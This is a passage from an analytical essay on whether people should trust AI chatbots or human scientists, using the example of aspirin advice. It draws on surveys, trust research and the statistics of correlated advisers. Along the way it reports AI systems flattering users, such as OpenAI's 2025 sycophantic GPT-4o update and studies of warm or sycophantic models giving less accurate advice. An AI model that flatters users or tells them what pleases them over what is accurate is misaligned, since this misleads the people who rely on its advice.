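A small amount of trust is still needed, because someone has to check that the kernel works and that the theorem, as written in Lean, means what mathematicians intend. If the definition of a group were wrong, the computer would correctly verify a proof of a different theorem. Experts can check those definitions without reading the 43.1 million lines, but a layperson still depends on them to do it.

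Very little of what the public asks AI is like this. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues analysed a large sample of conversations and found that nearly 80 per cent were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. About 4 per cent were for programming, where people can at least run the code to see whether it works.

A computer could help with only part of the question about aspirin. Given the chances of a heart attack and a serious bleed, with and without the drug, it could confirm that the chatbot's arithmetic was correct. It could not prove that the people in the trials were enough like the man for their results to apply to him, or determine how much worse he would find a heart attack than a bleed.

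## Shared humanity and the attribution of benevolence

Whether a heart attack would be worse than a serious bleed depends partly on what the man values, so he would like advice from someone who cares what happens to him. He may find it easier to believe that the scientist cares than that the chatbot does, because the scientist is human. "Shared humanity" can mean several things, each of which gives him a different reason to think that the scientist means well. The scientist can suffer the same harms as the man, may belong to the same social group, and has a mind that is capable of caring about him.

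### Exposure to the same harms

A scientist who has watched a parent recover from a heart attack knows what heart patients fear. Scientists also sometimes take the risks they recommend to others. In 1953, before the large trials of his polio vaccine, Jonas Salk injected himself, his wife and their three sons with it. That was good evidence that he believed the vaccine was safe.

It was weaker evidence that he cared about other people's children, since a selfish man would also take a vaccine he believed in. Most scientific advice carries no such risk for the person giving it. A 35-year-old heart researcher, for example, does not have to decide whether to take aspirin and does not share the man's risk of bleeding from it.

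A chatbot cannot bleed or have a heart attack, but it can draw on many patients' accounts to describe both in detail, which might help the man work out which he fears more. Because that help comes from knowledge, it is a reason to think the chatbot is competent rather than kind. The nearest equivalent to Salk's injection would be the developer's own staff following the chatbot's medical advice.

### Membership of the same group

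Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues (2025), in *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA*, tried to explain differences in trust that have been stable for 50 years. Women, Black people, rural residents, religious people, and people with less education or money all trust scientists less than other Americans do. These groups are also underrepresented in science. According to the University of Rochester's account of the study, *When people see themselves in science, they trust it more*, white men make up about two-thirds of the US scientific workforce, and 92 per cent of scientists come from non-rural areas.

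Members of the less trusting groups placed more trust in scientists who shared their characteristics, and thought them more benevolent and, in most cases, more honest. Women, for example, trusted women scientists more than they trusted male scientists. Among the more trusting groups, trust mostly did not depend on who the scientist was.

A shared background may increase trust by resolving a doubt that only some people have, about whether science serves people like them. This explanation is more likely than a simple preference for one's own kind, which the more trusting groups should also have shown. The Rochester account supports it. People who saw scientists as unlike themselves were more likely to question whether scientists were unbiased and whether scientific knowledge benefited "people like them", and these beliefs were strongly linked to trust. The link does not establish which belief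 came first. Representation also can't be the whole explanation, because Asian Americans reported high trust in scientists regardless of it.

A shared background can be informative as well as comforting. If the man lives two hours from a hospital, a serious bleed is more dangerous for him than for someone in a city, and a scientist from a rural area may be quicker to think of that. But it is an unreliable cue, since many people are indifferent to others from their home town.

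A chatbot has no home town. A developer could make it sound as if it had one, but this may not make people trust it more. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites a study in which people relied less on language models that wrote in the participants' own sociolect, the variety of a language that a social group uses.

### A mind that can care

Benevolence requires a mind, because only something with a mind can want to do good. Being human makes a scientist capable of concern for others but doesn't guarantee it, so people look for signs of what that particular scientist wants.

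One such sign is what they hear about the scientist's motives. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), Janet Yang and colleagues had 694 people read a story about a scientist who used AI to diagnose a sick child's rare disease. One version emphasised the scientist's achievements, another altruism, and a third neither. SciComm Bites' *Trust me, I'm a doctor*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the achievement version raised only the scientist's perceived competence, while the altruism version also raised perceived benevolence, integrity and general trustworthiness.

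Readers who thought the scientist was benevolent also identified with the scientist more, but ratings of competence and integrity were not linked to identification. Readers who identified more were more likely to believe that AI diagnosis would benefit society, and those who believed this were more willing to talk about it with others. Most participants were white, female and liberal, which matters because the altruistic version increased identification among liberals and moderates but not among conservatives.

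The scientist did much the same thing in every version, so readers were responding to a description of motives they could not check. A company could write an equally moving description of its chatbot.

Scientists do not start with a large advantage here either, since people tend to trust their competence more than their benevolence. *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in experts during the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that perceived competence is also sometimes more closely associated with trust than perceived benevolence is.

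Researchers disagree about whether current AI systems have any conscious experience, and nobody has established that a chatbot can care about its user. How people come to trust a chatbot depends on what they believe about its mind, whether or not those beliefs are right.

### Crediting a chatbot with a mind

People tend to credit chatbots with thought but not feeling. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated its ability to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but rated its capacity for sensations and emotions below that of everything except robots. Reading a news story that described the technology in human terms made no difference. More direct messages may have an effect, since *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*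 (2025) found that calling the systems companions changed which capacities people thought they had.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, examined whether such beliefs are associated with taking a chatbot's advice. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier, and it was right about 62 per cent of the time, no more often than the participants were. When the advice contradicted their answers, participants switched in 58 per cent of cases.

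Participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and 12 for those related to experience, such as fear and happiness. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence followed its advice more often. At a given level of perceived intelligence, those who credited it with more feeling followed its advice slightly less often.

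Fifty-seven per cent of people thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. Those who rated that possibility higher said they trusted ChatGPT more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice.

These are correlations, so they don't show that changing someone's view of a chatbot's mind would change how they treat its advice. Colombatto and colleagues also note that emotion might matter more in advice about relationships or mental health. A factual question, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, doesn't require sympathy. The man's question falls between the two, because he needs facts about risk and help deciding which risk to accept.

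### Warmth, empathy and competence

Experiments that vary a chatbot's manner can address both limitations. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 mostly young adults each hold 18 exchanges with a chatbot. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the minimal and maximal versions.

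| Quality | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no clear effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no clear effect |

Warmth increased how human the chatbot seemed the most, while competence most increased its perceived trustworthiness. A chatbot that appeared to share people's feelings seemed more human but no more trustworthy. The topic, which ranged from biology to relationship advice, explained little of the variation in ratings.

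The figure overstates how much competence would matter in practice. Trust rose by nearly two points between minimal and medium competence, but by only about a third of a point between medium and maximal. Most of the effect therefore came from a chatbot that the researchers had told to perform badly, which few people would choose to consult. Raising warmth above the medium level had no clear effect on trust.

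Warmth can also fail to increase trust, or even reduce it. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people saw submissive chatbots as slightly more benevolent than authoritative ones but did not trust them significantly more. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that people trusted a chatbot less, both emotionally and as a source of sound answers, when it made claims about its relationship with them. Reminders that it was an AI also reduced their confidence in its answers.

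Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth when it disagreed with human experts. They told 407 British adults about a fictional city where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then talked with an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. Between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had approved the budget changed their minds, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had rejected it moved towards the experts.

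The assistant evidently did not need to seem caring to change people's minds. The version that most reduced confidence in the experts had a neutral tone and did not refer to the participant's background. Adding praise and emojis made the drop in confidence about seven points smaller on a 100-point scale. Warmth had no detectable effect on trust in the assistant or on the final decision. The experiment does not establish that people prefer a machine to experts, since the assistant spoke last and the experts had no chance to reply. A human critic with the same arguments might have been just as persuasive.

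Warmth may have a larger effect when the chatbot is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a warm or neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. They agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm. Their accuracy on those questions did not fall detectably, perhaps because some of them would otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot above the middle of the warmth scale, so the study compared a warm chatbot with a slightly less warm one.

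### Human likeness and deference

These results broadly fit the argument in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that human likeness is "a vehicle, not a driver" of deference. On this account, people hand over a difficult judgement only to something that seems able to judge, and reasoning written out in human terms makes a chatbot seem able to. They defer when they also believe that the source knows more or reasons better than they do. Most people would not ask a stranger to calculate the dose of a drug, for example, even though they know that the stranger can think.

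The argument is conceptual and does not imply that visible reasoning always increases deference. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) provides experimental evidence that it can. Showing people an AI's reasoning made them trust it more, which slightly improved their accuracy when they and the AI had the same information. When people had information that the AI lacked, seeing its reasoning made them less likely to use that information, even though the researchers had told them what the AI was missing and made them reach their own decision first. Short explanations had about the same effect as long ones.

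The man might therefore give his old stomach ulcer too little weight after reading a page of careful reasoning, even though he knows he never mentioned it. This could happen even if he didn't think the chatbot cared about him. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes a study in which some clinicians saw explanations that contradicted medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

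### The machine heuristic

Some people trust a machine more because it isn't human. The machine heuristic is the assumption that a machine is more objective than a person because it has no feelings or interests. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish this positive version from a negative one, the assumption that machines cannot make subtle, subjective judgements.

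Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* describes a study in which researchers showed 676 Americans a social media post. They told participants whether a moderation system had flagged it as hate speech or a sign of suicidal thoughts, and whether the decision came from an AI, a person or both. People who generally distrusted others placed more trust in the AI's decisions, which the researchers attribute to a belief that machines are accurate and free of ideological bias. Conservatives were also more likely to trust the AI. Experienced users of technology trusted it less because they thought machines missed the nuances of language.

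Moderation favours the positive version because most people want a moderator to be even-handed. Patients also want someone to notice what is unusual about them. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, cite research in which people resisted medical AI because they expected it to neglect what made them unique.

### A patient who thinks experts are biased against him

People who doubt that scientists care about them may trust AI more than scientists, even though it isn't human. Suppose a man in a rural area believes that medical experts look down on people like him. He thinks a scientist who cared about him would be right 95 times in 100, but one who didn't would be careless and right only 70 times in 100. He expects a chatbot to be right 85 times in 100, whoever asks.

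Suppose a man expects a scientist who cares to be right 95 times in 100, one who doesn't care to be right 70 times, and a chatbot to be right 85 times. If he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the scientist cares, he expects the scientist to be right 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80 times in 100, so he prefers the chatbot. A neighbour who puts the chance at 90 per cent expects 92.5 correct answers and prefers the scientist. The two men agree about the chatbot's accuracy and disagree only about how likely the scientist is to care. With these figures, anyone who puts that chance below 60 per cent will prefer the chatbot.

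A suspicious man distrusts scientists partly because they are human. He worries that they belong to a group that looks down on him, and that they feel contempt for him, which only something with a mind can do. He has neither worry about a chatbot, so its lack of humanity makes him trust it more. The claim that lack of humanity lowers trust therefore holds, at most, for people who expect humans to treat them well.

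He might still distrust the chatbot if he saw it as the work of the same kind of people. Flanders and Nungsari distinguish two reasons for viewing AI favourably. People may trust institutions to manage it responsibly, or they may welcome it as a substitute for people they distrust. Their analysis of 40,960 respondents in 24 countries can't separate the two, because the survey asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity, not whom it should replace. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer, so enthusiasm for AI does not come mainly from people who have lost faith in science.

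A machine can treat people unfairly without feeling contempt for them. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost and treated this as a measure of how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Similarly, if medical research has neglected rural patients, a chatbot that learned from that research could give them worse advice.

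### What warm language shows about concern

A chatbot might tell the man that it is sorry about his father and wants to help him stay well. This is evidence of concern only if the chatbot would have been less likely to write it without any concern for him. Suppose the man thinks the scientist is as likely to care as not, and that 80 per cent of scientists who care would ask about his father, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't. If the scientist asks, the man should raise his estimate that the scientist cares from 50 to 67 per cent. If the developer has trained the chatbot to write kindly to nearly everyone, it would do so whether or not anything in the system resembled concern, so its kind words shouldn't change his estimate of whether it cares.

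Kindness takes a busy doctor time and effort, so it is some evidence of the doctor's priorities, even though doctors, like chatbots, learn a kind manner and some use it without feeling much. A chatbot's warm words mainly reflect a choice by its developer, who may want to comfort users, keep them as customers, or both.

The best evidence so far suggests that warm chatbots give worse advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then trained five models on them. The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by an average of 7.4 percentage points across tests of facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. When users said they were sad, the average gap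 grew to 11.9 points.

Training two of the models to write coldly did not have this effect, which suggests that the warmth was responsible rather than the extra training. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could have missed the problem.

Warmth need not always have this effect. All five models date from 2024, and the researchers trained them on warm wording without also rewarding them for correcting users. A developer could reward both. If a chatbot asked the man about ulcers, or told him something he didn't want to hear, he would learn more about whether it serves his interests than he would from its sympathy. Such a response would be some evidence of how it treats users when kindness and accuracy conflict, though it would not prove that it cares about him.

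The warm models did worst when a user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, with an error rate 12.1 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The man would be doing both if he wrote that he missed his father and was sure a daily aspirin would keep him from dying the same way.

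## Commercial ownership and the interests behind an answer

A company decides how the chatbot answers the man, and that company has its own interests. Such interests are one of Goldman's five cues. The man can ask who pays a scientist and already knows who pays for the chatbot, but it is less obvious what he should conclude about the chatbot, since its developer doesn't sell aspirin and gains nothing directly if he takes it.

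### University scientists and company scientists

The comparison between AI and scientists looks most favorable to AI when the scientist works at a university, and this version has some merit. Much of what a chatbot can tell the man about aspirin comes from trials and guidelines that universities and public bodies published. The chatbot's developer also has no more stake in this question than a university would. A scientist working for an aspirin manufacturer would have a much more obvious stake.

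A company scientist is still the closer match to an AI model, because an employer's power over the answer matters as well as its stake in the question. A university can't normally tell a heart researcher what to conclude, and a professor who disagrees with the university can say so in print. An AI developer chooses its model's training data, which answers to reward in training, and how much outsiders may see, and the model can't resign or publish a dissent.

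Drug research suggests how much a company's interest can matter. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled comparisons of company-funded studies with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results and 34 per cent more likely to draw favourable conclusions. They did no worse on the standard checks of method, so those checks alone would not have revealed the difference.

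Regulators see company scientists' trial results before a new drug goes on sale, a check that AI developers mostly escape. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals had published. The agency had judged about half of the trials positive, but 94 per cent of those in the journals appeared positive, because companies had left many disappointing trials unpublished or presented them as successes. Turner and colleagues could find this gap only because the agency had the results of all the trials. No regulator routinely receives such complete records of how a developer trained its chatbot.

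### How an employer affects trust in scientists

The public already distinguishes between these kinds of scientist. *Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) examines the British survey in which scientists at private companies scored much lower than scientists in general. The Policy Institute at King's College London ran the survey with the charity Sense about Science, and Wellcome paid for it. The polling company YouGov questioned 4,262 UK adults from 8 to 11 May 2026. The report counts a rating of seven or more out of ten as high trust, and Research Agenda quotes its main figures.

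| Scientists | Share of public with high trust |
|---|---|
| In general | 63% |
| Working on climate | 54% |
| Working in government | 42% |
| Working in private companies | 34% |

Only 5 per cent gave scientists in general a rating of three or lower. The share of people with high trust was 21 points lower for government scientists than for scientists in general, and only another eight points lower for company scientists. Because government scientists don't work for shareholders, this suggests that profit is only part of what worries people about company scientists. People may be suspicious of any employer with an agenda. Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers*, from a separate series of UK surveys, found that trust in both government and private company scientists had fallen since 2019.

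In the King's survey, 46 per cent of respondents agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders don't like, and 16 per cent disagreed. Thirty-six per cent thought that scientists intentionally keep their work secret, and 27 per cent disagreed. Fewer respondents, 28 per cent, thought that scientists ignore evidence that contradicts their work, and 33 per cent disagreed.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that trust depends more on whether people feel scientists are on "the side of people like them" than on whether they see scientists as expert. According to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026), 71 per cent of Green supporters felt that scientists were on their side, compared with 60 per cent of Labour supporters, 50 per cent of Conservatives and 32 per cent of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Half of Reform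 supporters thought that scientists conspire with politicians and business, compared with 27 per cent of the public. The divide was widest over climate scientists, with 84 per cent of Green supporters and 19 per cent of Reform supporters having high trust in them.

Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show that feeling that scientists are on one's side produces trust. That feeling is also so similar to trust that a strong link between them is unsurprising. But the result fits the other evidence that people doubt scientists' motives more than their knowledge.

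The survey also asked what would make people trust scientists more. The most popular answers were correcting misinformation (45 per cent), explaining how their work improves ordinary people's lives (44 per cent) and explaining what is still uncertain (31 per cent). A chatbot can do all three in every conversation, at almost no cost to its developer. It might gain users' trust that way without them learning anything about whose interests the developer serves.

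### What people think of AI developers

If chatbots resemble company scientists, 34 per cent is a better first guess than 63 per cent for the share of people who would trust them. American polling on technology companies suggests a similar level of trust. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33 per cent of US adults told the Pew Research Center in November 2026 that they had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests.

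*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports how 1,754 adults answered when Pew asked about tech leaders between 16 and 23 November. Four per cent had a great deal of confidence in them, 29 per cent a fair amount, 45 per cent not much and 22 per cent none. The total with at least a fair amount was 33 per cent. Elected officials got 32 per cent, a difference smaller than the 2.6-point margin of error, although Ludwig describes the total for tech leaders as lower than for the other groups. Business leaders did slightly better, at 38 per cent.

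When Pew Research Center asked the same question in October 2025, 77 per cent of Americans had confidence in scientists and 36 per cent in business leaders (*Trust in Science Survey*, 2026). Americans therefore seem to regard tech leaders much as they regard other executives. However, "tech leaders" also includes people who sell phones or run online shops.

A poll by CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Lahiri (2026) reports in *AI has failed to win people's trust* that a majority distrusted each of them. Distrust was lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65 per cent, and highest for Alex Karp of Palantir, at 81 per cent. About 75 per cent distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, gives 69 per cent for Sam Altman of OpenAI.

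The respondents were all aged 18 to 34, so these figures don't describe Americans in general. They may also exaggerate hostility, because an answer of "don't trust" could mean either distrust or only a lack of trust. RAND's *Examining public trust in science* distinguishes a lack of trust, which may only reflect a lack of interest, from distrust, which involves a belief that someone may mislead or act in bad faith. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) puts trust in Nadella at 35 per cent and records nobody as undecided, although many young people have presumably never thought about him.

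Other evidence suggests that the low ratings aren't only about famous executives. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026*, Americans on balance trusted AI only for personal use. Dror Walter and colleagues have found that Americans rate scientists who work on AI below scientists in general.

### Merton on what restrains scientists

Doubts about developers could be unfair, so it also matters what keeps a source's interests out of its answers. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account for science in a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*. He described four norms that scientists learn and enforce on one another. They should judge claims by impersonal standards, subject them to organised scrutiny, keep personal gain from shaping what they report (disinterestedness), and share their findings openly. Merton called this last norm "communism", because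 discoveries belong to everyone and the discoverer keeps only the credit.

Merton thought fraud was rare in science because other experts check the results, not because scientists are unusually unselfish. He also saw that this protection weakens when experts deal mainly with laypeople, who can't check the results, so experts have more to gain by exploiting their ignorance. An AI developer is in that position because most of its customers are laypeople, and they ask their questions in private.

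Scientists don't always follow the norms either. In *Normative Dissonance in Science* (2007), Melissa Anderson and colleagues analysed an earlier survey of US researchers and found that most endorsed the norms but thought that other scientists often broke them. Still, colleagues disapprove of a scientist who hides data, whereas it is ordinary business practice for a company to keep its methods secret.

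Ownership can affect a chatbot's answers through what the developer makes the model say, what keeps users coming back, and what the developer withholds from outsiders.

### What the owner wants the model to say

The clearest case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version named low birth rates, a subject Musk had raised for years.

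Stuart Thompson and colleagues reported this in the *New York Times* article *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). They also put 41 political questions to different versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third. Musk evidently found it easier to change a particular answer than to give the model a consistent outlook.

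Developers can steer a model during training or by rewriting the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. New instructions take effect almost at once for every user. A university president who disliked what the professors were saying about birth rates could not change all their minds that quickly.

Most owners have no strong opinion on whether a 58-year-old should take aspirin, so the man has little to fear from this kind of interference. He would have more reason to worry if he asked whether governments should regulate AI, whether a rival's chatbot was better, or whether he should rely on chatbots for medical advice at all. The developer has a stake in those answers, as a drug company does in its own drug.

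### What keeps users coming back

Even a developer with no interest in what the man does about aspirin may want him to keep using its product. People like agreement and praise, so training that rewards a model for pleasing them can teach it to flatter them.

This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automatic tests looked good and the users who tried it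 seemed to like it.

OpenAI's model may have come to flatter users without anyone at the company intending it. The company measured what users liked and trained the model to provide more of it. A charity that relied on the same ratings could have made the same mistake, but a company whose income depends on returning users has a stronger reason to rely on those ratings.

Milder flattery is harder to notice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A chatbot might flatter the man in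 the same way if he told it that he had already decided to start taking aspirin.

Advertising gives a company another reason to keep people talking to its chatbot. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to keep advertisements separate from the answers, not to let them influence what ChatGPT recommends, and to show none near sensitive subjects such as health. It also said it doesn't train ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. If OpenAI keeps these promises, the man won't see an advertisement for aspirin under ChatGPT's advice.

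Keeping advertisements separate from answers matters because people are bad at spotting them when the two are mixed. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues gave 179 people chatbots with or without unlabelled product placements in their responses. Participants struggled to notice the advertising and rated the responses that contained it more highly. Once they learned about it, they found it manipulative. Users can see whether a company labels its advertisements, but they can't see what it rewarded in training, so they have to take OpenAI's word for that.

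### What the developer withholds

A company can limit what outsiders publish about it, as a recent assessment of Anthropic shows. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

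That may be a good reason. Someone who fears a reckless race between AI companies would not want Anthropic to publish a guide to going faster. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would black out the same pages, so a reader can't tell the motive from the redactions. Readers of a scientific paper don't have this problem, because under Merton's norm of open communication, scientists are supposed to show the evidence whatever their motives.

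Anthropic did let METR see the data, and METR concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. Few people could have established this without access. As in Hardwig's situation, the public can learn from an outside expert, here METR, even when it can't see the evidence, provided it trusts the expert.

Secrecy affects the man's question about aspirin indirectly, by making it harder for anyone to discover that a developer has slanted its answers or trained its model to flatter. This weakens the incentive to be honest, which depends largely on the chance of being caught. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by Stanford researchers, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models, including the data they use and the effects on users. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, although the criteria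 had also become stricter.

### Careers and funders

Defenders of AI can point out that scientists have interests too. They want promotion and grants, and a researcher who has spent 20 years arguing for aspirin won't want to find that it does little good. Even the public's idea of a scientist who serves society can make scientists seem less credible. Times Higher Education's *Funders’ focus on impact ‘making scientists seem less credible’* (2026) reports a UK–Swedish survey in which scientists appeared to be trusted less than business people and campaigners, which conflicts with Pew's result.

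This is a good answer to anyone who says a source must have no interests, but it doesn't close any of the three routes, because science relies on scientists with different interests being able to check one another. If a researcher has a grant from an aspirin maker, others without such a grant can read the same trials and challenge the researcher's conclusions. Wellcome therefore advises scientists to publish their funding sources and explain how they make decisions, instead of assuming people will take their independence for granted. An AI developer could follow the same advice by disclosing what it rewards in training.

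### Losing customers

A developer that misleads people also risks losing them to a competitor. This removes much of the owner's power to dictate answers, at least where users can tell that the answers have been dictated. Grok's users quickly noticed when the opinions in its answers changed, and anyone who disliked the changes could switch to another chatbot.

The threat of losing customers does much less to deter flattery, because customers like it. Suppose that out of every 100 people who ask an AI for advice, ten more come back if it flatters them than if it is candid, but 20 get bad advice as a result of the flattery. If one in eight of those 20 finds out and leaves, the company loses 2.5 users and gains ten. It would lose users overall only if more than half of the people misled found out and left.

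OpenAI's experience supports both points. The flattery in its April 2025 update was so crude that users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update. But when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users missed the older model's warmth and protested, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Competition is weaker still against secrecy, because customers can't punish a company for what they never learn about.

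### Open-weight models

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and test it. This limits a developer's ability to shape answers in secret, because outsiders can ask the model as many questions as they like and the developer can't quietly alter a copy someone has already downloaded.

It can also help people correct what an owner made a model say. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and users found that it avoided subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In February the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer questions about those subjects, though this meant that a company was again choosing which biases to remove.

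Releasing a model's weights does little to reduce flattery, because any flattery learned in training stays in the weights. People who run the model themselves can, however, avoid the advertisements that a company might add to its own app. Developers seldom release the training data or a record of what they rewarded, so outsiders may find a slant without being able to tell what caused it.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre have released much more about their language model, Apertus. In September 2025 they published the model with its weights, details of its training data and their methods. They don't depend on advertising or returning customers, so it is fair to compare their model to a university scientist. But when it appeared, Apertus was much less capable than the best commercial models. If the man had asked Apertus about aspirin instead, the advice would have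 been free of a company's interests but probably less reliable.

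## Uniform behaviour at scale and the value of agreement

If the man doubts one chatbot's advice about aspirin, he can ask four others. When all five tell him not to take it, he may feel that he has five independent opinions. Goldman counts agreement among experts as a cue, but it is informative only if they could easily have disagreed. Chatbots that learned from much the same text may all make the same mistake.

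### Why agreement among scientists is evidence

In 2018 three large trials reported on daily aspirin for people with no history of heart disease. ASCEND studied people with diabetes in Britain, ASPREE studied mostly people over 70 in Australia and the United States, and ARRIVE studied people at moderate risk in seven countries. None found that the benefits clearly outweighed the bleeding. Different teams ran the trials, so an error in one team's records could not have affected the other two. Bayer, which sells aspirin, paid for ARRIVE and presumably hoped for a better result. The most likely reason the results agreed is that aspirin does most such people little good overall.

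However, the trials were only partly independent. All three used a 100-milligram tablet with a coating that protects the stomach, and some researchers suspect that the coating makes aspirin less effective. If so, all the trials may have underestimated aspirin's effect.

Scientists also share textbooks, teachers and journals, and sometimes they are wrong together. For much of the twentieth century, doctors agreed that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was usually the cause. Thousands of doctors had held the old view, but most had learned it in medical school and never tested it, so their number added little to the evidence.

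### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose that eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question, that each is right 70 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the chance of that is:

P = Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The group does much better than any of its members because the judges who are right usually outvote those who are wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If every judge is better than chance and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

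If ten of the eleven judges are copies of the first, all eleven vote the same way, so the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge.

Most real groups fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the correlation of errors, r, which is 0 when the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always make them together. A group of n judges is then worth this many independent ones:

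effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from averaging. If *n* independent estimates each have variance *v* (a measure of how widely they scatter), their average has variance *v*/*n*. If each pair of estimates instead has correlation *r*, the average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The formula gives the smaller number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

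Suppose, using invented values, that r is 0.1 among scientists and 0.6 among AI models. A hundred scientists would then count as 100 / 10.9, or about 9 independent opinions, and five AI models as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 when r is 0.6.

Correlation between advisers matters most for the risk that they are all wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated groups of advisers who were each right 70 per cent of the time. The chance that 14 independent advisers are all wrong is about 1 in 20 million. A correlation of 0.5 (defined slightly differently from r) raised it to about 1 in 67.

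### How often language models make the same mistakes

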